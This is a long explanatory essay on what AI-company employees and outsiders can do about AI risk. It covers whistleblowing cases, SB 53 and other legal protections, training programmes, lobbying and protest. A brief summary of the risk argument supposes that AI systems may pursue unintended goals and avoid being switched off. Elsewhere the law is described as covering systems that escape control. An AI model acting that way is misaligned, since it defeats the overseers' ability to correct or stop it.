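An employee risks little by signing a statement with a thousand colleagues, but usually has to take a more exposed step to change a particular decision. The main options, ordered roughly from the least to the most an employee stands to lose, are to ask for a risk assessment, move to safety research, raise a concern internally, decline a task openly, report to a regulator, speak in public, and resign. The order isn't reliable, because some people have lost their jobs over work they considered routine, while others have criticised the industry in public and kept theirs.

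### Asking for a risk assessment

An employee can ask who has assessed a project's risks and whether staff may read the result. The question accuses nobody, and a manager who has no answer may look for one. Outsiders seldom hear about such requests when they succeed, so the closest documented case is a failure. Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, writes that the company never evaluated the limits he proposed. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions and that about 600 Google employees opposed the contract.

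Turner wanted Google to hold out against an important customer. An engineer who asks to see one test result before a release is asking for only an hour of someone's time, so she should have a better chance of getting what she wants. If her manager refuses even that, the refusal can help her decide whether to go further.

### Moving to safety research

In August 2024 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do hands-on research again. He left for a start-up about six months later, and outsiders can't tell what his move to Anthropic achieved. The move put his career at little risk, because any AI company would have hired him. A less famous engineer may have to start again as a junior member of a new team.

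A transfer also achieves little if the new team's work doesn't affect what the company builds. Before moving, a researcher can ask which decisions the team's results have changed in the past year. If nobody can name one, the researcher might do more good by staying and asking awkward questions about the current project.

### Raising a concern internally

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo at OpenAI arguing that the company did too little to protect its models and methods from spies. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board. By his account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, HR then gave him an official warning. When OpenAI fired him in April 2024, the main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, but he says the company also told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI later told *The New York Times*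 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. He later founded a large investment fund, so the firing did his career no lasting harm. It is unclear whether the memo improved OpenAI's security.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak attributed his firing to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, although talking to METR was his job. In Koch's *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. In the same article, Balesni says he heard that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with OpenAI's leaders on a commitment between companies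 to keep AI systems' reasoning comprehensible.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details that would let outsiders check these claims. Koch isn't neutral either, since he helps AI whistleblowers and wrote the article with Turner and another advocate, Amber Scorah.

A similar dispute had arisen in January, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this is a warning to everyone still at the company. Firings can silence people even when the company had a good reason for them,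 because an engineer who sees a one-in-three chance that three colleagues lost their jobs for raising concerns will hesitate to raise her own.

### Declining a task openly

In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that would keep a customer's data on physically separate machines and help Google win sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported in June that a senior executive had postponed the feature after hearing their objections, and that like-minded colleagues treated the nine as heroes. By 2024, however, Google was selling an air-gapped cloud service to American military and intelligence agencies.

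The nine had leverage because they were influential, acted together and refused before anyone had promised the feature to a customer. They also told their managers what they would not do. An engineer who instead pretends to cooperate and works badly on purpose gives the company no chance to respond to the objection, and may leave faults in a system that other people rely on. Once managers suspect this, they have less reason to trust anyone who raises a concern.

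According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), some DeepMind staff in London want a formal union agreement that would let people decline projects on ethical grounds, especially automated killing and surveillance. The organisers hope to negotiate for about 1,200 employees. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November two unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Google says it has consistently listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. Even if the unions win the ballot, Google could refuse to negotiate about ethical objections, because British law generally obliges employers to negotiate with a union recognised this way only about pay, hours and holidays.

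### Reporting to a regulator

In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from leaving its non-profit's control. Fortune reports that less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked to submit their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the same plan. In May, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring went ahead in October on conditions that included some protection for the non-profit's safety committee.

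The letter probably helped, but Musk and many charities were pressing for the same thing, so how much it helped is unknown. The former employees risked less than current staff would have, since OpenAI could no longer fire them. They could also appeal to an unusually suitable regulator, because attorneys general supervise charities and could block the plan. No official has comparable power to stop a training run just because it seems reckless.

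Current employees who report usually do so in secret. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Senators then sent OpenAI questions, which the Office of Senator Schatz published. In one, they noted that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it did so itself.

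### Speaking in public

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that year, risking nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff that it would not take their shares.

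Kokotajlo therefore kept his money, and thousands of current and former employees became freer to speak. The case is one of the clearest successes by an individual at an AI company. It depended on written terms that a journalist could print and few people would defend, whereas a worry about how a future model might behave is much harder to document.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and criticized them for calling OpenAI reckless but giving few details. This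 is partly unfair, because the signatories were objecting to confidentiality. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and still works there two years later. But he had said he had nothing in particular to warn about, so his case doesn't show that DeepMind would tolerate a specific accusation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London are frustrated by legally binding limits on what they can say.

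### Resigning

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced in January 2025 that he had left two months earlier. He said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. His announcement got some press coverage but didn't noticeably change what OpenAI did. He later joined other former employees in writing a letter to the attorneys general, and the letter probably had more effect.

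Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also resigned. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as for the posts announcing the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

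Coxon's colleagues may explain much of the difference. People had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The break-ins that summer had also made the warning easier to believe.

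Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", and four days after the resignation he published his call for a slowdown. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei gave other reasons, and he may have been drafting the essay for weeks. The posts had a clearer effect on public attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest in AI risk after them, which the company heads' calls then reinforced. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Sanders already favoured strict regulation, so Coxon probably prompted him to speak up but didn't change his mind.

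A researcher can resign only once, and doing so leaves the colleagues who stay with one fewer ally. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of very capable AI. By his count, the staff working on those risks had fallen from about 30 to 16 in a few months. Someone who leaves silently, as Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, makes the full sacrifice of resigning but gives up most of its effect.

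### Legal protection in December 2026

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. But an AI company can do something extremely dangerous without breaking the law, and employees who report the danger may then not be protected. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap. The table compares it with the alternatives.

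| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's special protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues who can investigate |
| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
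| EU rules | Employees, contractors and suppliers whose contracts come under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | The EU's AI Office and other authorities |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees | Breaches of the law and substantial, specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below human extinction, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the definition still excludes many risks. It only covers cases where an AI system helps make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An employee who fears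 that criminals will direct a model to attack hospitals therefore has no claim under this definition, even if more than 50 patients could die.

It is also unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety incidents, which include harmful thefts of a model and losses of control that injure people. A court might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous abilities, but lawmakers removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to the California Assembly's analysis. LawAI also notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even if danger is imminent.

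The law is stronger once a case reaches court. Under *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025), an employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the firing. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway. Damages from a lawsuit are a more serious deterrent than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 classes as large.

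In the EU, people who work with AI companies can report to the AI Office anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office should acknowledge a report within seven working days and give feedback on its response within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation for these reports began on 2 August 2026. On the same day, the AI Office gained formal powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models, though it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). An American employee can use the tool, but AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, says the protection applies only to people whose contracts come under EU law.

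The United States appears to have no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote, but Congress had not passed it when they wrote in August. Grassley's 2025 bill would let someone who suffered retaliation get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Its main advantage over SB 53 is that it would cover serious dangers without a threshold of 50 casualties.

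### An engineer who thinks a safety test was skipped

Suppose Leila is an engineer in San Francisco at a large frontier AI company. In its published safety framework, the company promises to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons before staff use it. On Monday her team starts using a new model, and she can't find any record of the test.

There may be an innocent explanation. The testers may have filed the result under the model's old code name, or the framework may allow the company to rely on tests of a nearly identical model. Leila should read the framework's exact wording and then write to the person responsible: "Could you point me to the biological test results for this model?" This takes about ten minutes, and if the results don't exist, she will have a dated record of her polite question and the answer.

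Suppose the answer is that the team was busy and will run the test next month. Leila would do better to report that the company has broken its promise than that the model is dangerous. SB 53 requires large frontier companies to follow their published frameworks, so skipping the test breaks the law. Any employee can report that violation, whether or not her job involves safety, and she doesn't have to estimate how many people could die. She needs only reasonable cause to believe the violation happened, so the law should still protect her if it later turns out that the company did run the test.

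Leila can report the missing test to her manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, or to the state attorney general. SB 53 also requires large companies to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it guarantees access only to employees who deal with critical safety incidents. The company must tell those employees each month what it has done about their report. Anonymity may not protect Leila much if only six people knew about the missing test. She should write down what she saw and when, and talk to a lawyer before copying any files, because a company that wants to fire a critic can look for a breach of confidentiality as a reason.

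Small changes to the example would weaken Leila's position. If the framework says only that the company "aims to" run the test, skipping it may be legal. She would then need to hold a safety role and argue that the danger meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If she is a contractor, California's law probably doesn't protect her. If she worked in Paris under a French contract, she could report to the AI Office even as a contractor, since the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. If she posts about the missing test on X, she can't count on SB 53 to protect her.

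A report might also achieve little. California can fine the company up to $1 million, but LawAI notes that the state office that receives incident reports has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. Leila's question to the person responsible may achieve more than any later step, if it embarrasses the team into running the test on Tuesday.

### Whether concerned people should work at frontier companies at all

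Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. People who defend staying agree with Anthropic's founders that some safety research requires the newest models. They also want somebody worried to be present when a company decides whether to release one. Balesni's work is an example of what an insider can attempt, since an outsider would have struggled to bring OpenAI's executives and board into talks about a joint commitment.

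Critics reply that concerned employees also help to build the systems they fear. This is clearest for someone in Coxon's old job, because better pretraining makes a model more capable whatever the researcher thinks about risk. How much a researcher's contribution matters depends on who would otherwise do the work. Safety research can also make models more capable, as training from human feedback did.

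A separate objection is that employees have a financial stake in the company's decisions. If an employee has $2 million in company shares and expects a long pause to cut their value by a quarter, she stands to lose $500,000 if the company decides that a pause is necessary. She may still assess the question fairly, but a judge with the same stake would have to withdraw from the case. The examples of Coxon and Kokotajlo show that some people will risk their shares, but not how many colleagues kept quiet to protect theirs.

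Critics also fear that employees' views change gradually. A new employee may plan to leave if the company drops an important promise, and then find each change reasonable as it comes. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Anthropic had argued that stopping alone would not help while competitors carried on. If so, that was also true when the company made the pledge, so someone who joined because of it should ask what has changed. Employees may also change their minds for good reasons, since they see evidence that outsiders don't.

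Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody has collected. To measure the influence of safety staff, companies could let outside researchers read the records of their release decisions and count how often an objection from safety staff led to a delay, an extra test or a cancelled project. A low count could understate their influence, because managers may drop risky plans when they expect an objection. But if safety staff had objected to fifty releases and delayed none, it would be hard to argue that they should stay for the sake of influence.

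To find out whether working at a frontier company changes people's views on risk, researchers could survey people who receive job offers from these companies and ask them the same questions two years later, with those who declined as the comparison group. If both groups became less worried, progress in safety might explain it. If only those who accepted became less worried, something about the job probably caused the change, though researchers couldn't tell from the survey whether it was the salary or what people had learned.

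An easier way to test the financial objection is to look at vesting dates. Companies usually set them when they hire someone, so the dates have little to do with how dangerous the latest model is. If employees' public criticism jumps in the month after their shares vest, money was probably keeping some of them quiet. A jump in resignations would be weaker evidence, because people who leave for other reasons, such as boredom, also wait for their shares to vest.

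Until someone does this research, the case for joining is strongest for a safety researcher who can delay a release and whose savings don't depend on the company. It is weakest for someone who joins a pretraining team hoping to gain influence later. Coxon spent three years on such teams, and his known influence came from leaving.

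## What people outside the AI companies can do

People outside the frontier companies can learn the subject, train for safety research, talk to researchers they know, change career, give money, write to legislators or protest. The evidence is best for writing to legislators and protesting, because political scientists have studied both for decades, though rarely in connection with AI. Most of the evidence on the other options comes from organisations assessing themselves.

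### Learning the subject

Someone who can't explain the argument for catastrophic risk will have little success persuading a researcher or a legislator's staff. The reading list below alternates between worried and sceptical writers, because a person who reads several alarming books in a row will probably read the first sceptic just to look for mistakes.

1. *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio and colleagues had full control of its content. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so readers should add the UN panel's September brief.
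2. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see which one they reject.
3. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can control it with ordinary tools such as audits and limits on access.
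4. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, for the most confident version of the argument.
5. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that AI could improve itself explosively. It goes well with the paper by Chan and colleagues, who estimate the quantities on which the answer depends.

A reader can finish the list without understanding it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test for political arguments in which a person states the other side's view so well that its supporters can't tell an opponent wrote it. Readers can apply this test to AI risk by stating the argument well enough that a believer accepts it, and the main objection well enough that a critic does.

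Most informed people who believe AI poses a catastrophic risk would accept something like this summary of their argument: "Companies reward AI systems for results, so a system may learn to pursue something the companies didn't intend. A system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. If such systems become far more capable than people, we may be unable to correct them." "AI will become conscious and turn on us" is not an accurate summary, because hardly any of them argue that.

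"It's only autocomplete" is a poor summary of the skeptical view. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept a summary that says doing well on tests doesn't give a system power over the world, because people decide what it is allowed to access, adopt new technology slowly, and learn from each failure what to restrict.

The reader can then show both paragraphs to people who hold those views and ask what they would change. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried participants roughly passed this test and still disagreed, so passing it doesn't show which side is right.

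### Courses, fellowships and workshops

BlueDot Impact runs free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which people take in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which covers where AI is heading and what would make it go well, and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Complete beginners can try a 90-minute introduction first.

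BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni and advertises that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term. At that rate, about 2,500 alumni would have found one. BlueDot's co-founder, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people worked full time on making AI go well. It is more likely that the definition is generous, or that the rate covers only some graduates, than that BlueDot trained most of the field.

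An older evaluation, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, is more informative. It follows the 342 people accepted onto the course from 450 applicants that year. At the start, 18 of them worked on AI safety. Two years later 123 did, a rise of 105. But 85 of those 105 had already written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would be doing something else without the course. The course cost about £440 a student, which is £1,400 for each additional person in AI safety if all 105 are attributed to it, and £7,500 if only those 20 are.

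ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches programmers and scientists the practical skills of safety research. Participants work in pairs on exercises in looking inside models, training them with rewards and testing them for dangerous abilities, and then do a project. According to ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 course, 571 people applied and were screened with a coding test and then interviews. Twenty-seven started the course and 26 finished. They rated their own skill at testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after, and guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken nearly twice as long.

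By the end of the course, six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had those offers before it began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications came about because the person was at ARENA. These two applications are better evidence that the course had an effect than the six jobs are, though neither applicant had been hired yet.

MATS is a 12-week research fellowship in Berkeley and London, where each fellow works with an experienced mentor, often from a frontier company. It pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and accepts people in policy and biosecurity as well as programmers. According to MATS's website, applicants take a reasoning test, and those on the main technical track also take a coding test of three to five hours, before mentors choose among them. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about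 120 got offers, according to an analysis of MATS's selection process.

People without a technical background have fewer choices. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential courses, with one track for governance and strategy. The research centre GovAI trains people for policy work, and in 2025 its alumni went to places including the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind.

The research organisation FAR.AI comes closest to the original idea of educating established AI researchers. It holds its alignment workshops next to the big machine-learning conferences, so a professor already in town needs only an extra day or two to attend. Over 300 researchers came to the San Diego workshop (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025). Nearly 200 people came to the next one, in Seoul in July 2026, FAR.AI reports in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026: What We Learned*. Academics and company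 researchers, including Noam Brown of OpenAI, gave talks there on subjects such as model testing and oversight.

Everything at these workshops is off the record unless a speaker agrees otherwise, according to the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* page. That should help academics who fear their colleagues will think they are cranks. FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published any figures on whether attendees later change their research. It could find out with little effort by comparing attendees' papers with those of people who accepted an invitation but then couldn't travel.

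### Why placement figures overstate the effect

MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that about 80% work in the field, a preliminary figure based on his informal judgment of what counted. Neither figure shows how many would have gone into this work without a fellowship.

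Suppose 75 of every 100 MATS fellows end up in AI safety, and so do 55 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship then added 20 people to the field. If half of those 20 took jobs that somebody equally good would have filled, it added only 10. MATS spends about $43,000 on each fellow's stipend and computing power, which is about $58,000 for each alumnus in the field but $430,000 for each of the 10 people added. The 55 and the half are invented, because nobody has measured them.

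In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 training programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She points out that 30% of MATS alumni in one survey said they would have joined without a stipend, and people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. Alumni also credit MATS with a stronger CV about as often as with better research skills, and a stronger CV may mainly help one applicant beat another to the same job.

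Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner. In a survey from about 2024, 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. He also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS.

Thomas-Walters proposes an easy way to test what a programme adds. Programmes score their applicants, and someone just below the cut-off is probably about as able as someone just above it. Comparing the two groups' careers 18 months later would show what difference the programme made, and most of that information is on LinkedIn. One organiser objected that the purpose of a course is to help its best three participants, and this test leaves them out. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the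 most likely to succeed without help. Hobbhahn's case suggests that this isn't always true, but one founder's opinion of his own career isn't enough to be sure.

Training programmes for safety researchers can also add to capabilities research. ARENA tries to select people who will work on safety, because the skills it teaches are just as useful for building more powerful models. In a 2024 survey, two MATS alumni said they did pretraining work at Anthropic, one of them alongside alignment work. That is a small number, but a programme that counts every job at a frontier company as a success would miss any increase.

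### Talking to researchers, changing career and giving money

Many outsiders have a friend or relative who works on AI. The advice on one-to-one conversations applies here too, but the evidence for it is weak, since 15% of Gates's interviewees took new action but there was no comparison group. A friend usually knows less about machine learning than Gates did but has more of the researcher's trust, and can ask a sincere question that needs no expertise, such as "What would your company have to see before it stopped?" The researcher may never have had to answer it, though asking it every time they meet is likely to strain the friendship.

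Changing career is a much bigger commitment, and before deciding it helps to know how many others are entering the field. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, which is about the size of the whole field by Erwan's count. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can run organisations or choose grants. If so, a hospital administrator with fifteen years' experience may be harder to replace than a brilliant graduate, and is also less exposed to AI systems that take over junior research.

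A sensible order is to take a course in the evenings, do a small project, apply for jobs, and only then resign. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who are leaving a job to enter the field, which reduces the financial risk. Once applicants have an offer, they can ask the employer whom it would hire if they declined. If the other candidate is just as good, their move would add little, and they could look for a post that has stayed empty.

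Donations are replaceable too. BlueDot has raised $35 million, so another $50 will hardly change what it does. AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It is also the only one of Thomas-Walters's 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least flattering estimate. A small gift is more likely to affect what the camp can do, though this doesn't show that the camp does more good per dollar.

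Small donors also have less information than large ones. According to Kidd, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS in detail but never shared the results. Large funders can still leave gaps that small donors could fill. Arkose closed because it lacked $200,000, which 200 people could have raised by giving $1,000 each. Before giving, a donor can ask an organisation what it would do with the next $10,000 and what it would cut without that money.

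### Writing to legislators

ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026. Its staff began in Britain in December 2024 with no political contacts. They wrote to parliamentarians, met those who agreed, and asked them to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems.

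By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed on to ControlAI's campaign. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, about 6% of the members of its two chambers. Roughly half of those who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with about three staff working on it. The People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on leaving the EU, recruited 87 in a year with the help of political insiders, and the climate campaign Zero Hour recruited about 45 a year. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

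Some of the comparisons make ControlAI look better than they should. Any campaign signs up the easiest people first, so a rate measured over ControlAI's first 16 months will usually be higher than one averaged over Zero Hour's five and a half years. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125" in late July, so recruitment may have slowed, unless he was using an old figure. The statement was also easy for members of the governing party to sign, because it asked the government to keep a promise it had already made.

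Signatures also don't change the law by themselves. ControlAI's supporters obtained two debates in the House of Lords and proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered the amendment by May. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how its staff then began to argue for a ban on superintelligence. The 125 signatories had not signed up to a ban, so their number is a poor guide to how many lawmakers would vote for one.

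Citizens can write to their politicians. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, and lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If each email took five minutes, each signature took about 80 to 170 hours. ControlAI's three advisers spent very roughly 60 hours on each signature they obtained. Professional briefings were more efficient, but by less than one might expect, and the emails came from people who would not otherwise have spent the time on politics.

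In a more encouraging randomised experiment, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) had constituents telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points. Calls about AI may have less effect, because few legislators would defend bullying and no industry was spending millions to defeat the bill. But the callers asked for a vote on a specific bill, and people who write to legislators about AI can now do the same.

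### What a letter to Congress can ask for

Three bills on frontier AI were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them from the point of view of people who want strong rules. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

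| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A company needs approval to release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, legal liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

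People who want strict rules object that the FRONTIER Act would leave too much to the companies. Without binding standards, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety plan even if the plan was poor. Businesses object that they might have to satisfy many sets of rules, because the new version of the bill lets states go further. The original bill in July would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not put his name to the new version.

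The MONITOR Act focuses on release, which may be too late, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. Licensing also gives officials a way to reward friends and punish critics, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this worry is reasonable. Large companies can wait for a licence more easily than small ones can, so licensing is again open to the charge of regulatory capture.

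Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company's own staff used them, and officials could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace companies are automating their research, the rules could come too late to govern that change. Opponents can also argue that limits on growth would help China catch up. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which might deter small firms and anyone who publishes a model for free, since they can't supervise what it does on other people's computers.

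None of these bills is close to a vote. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the House in summer 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for its own AI bills (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), even though a Republican and a Democrat were jointly pressing for a vote on one of them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bills that haven't become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so a letter sent in December should ask what the member will do in the next Congress.

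For example, a voter who favours strict rules might write, "Please co-sponsor the SAFE AI Act when its sponsors introduce it, and ask them to require tests before internal use within six months, not eighteen." A voter who thinks the danger is exaggerated might write, "Please support outside audits and incident reports, but oppose any bill that makes companies ask permission to release a model." Either letter gives the member's staff a specific request to answer. A sentence about the writer's job or town also helps, because congressional staff say personal messages influence undecided members more than form letters do.

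### Whether protest helps

Protest has changed votes on other issues. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, when American conservatives protested against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people at home in some places, so the size of each rally was partly a matter of luck. Places with dry weather had bigger rallies and more Republican votes the following year, and each extra protester led to well over one extra vote.

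Protest can also backfire. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near non-violent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, enough to decide a close election. In experiments by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020), people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking a motorway, identified less with the protesters and supported their cause less.

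Moderate groups may still benefit from extreme ones. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that a radical group's tactics made people more supportive of a moderate group with the same aims, because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. A movement might therefore gain from tactics that make the people who use them unpopular. But relying on this is risky when the public knows little about the subject, because people may not know that moderates exist.

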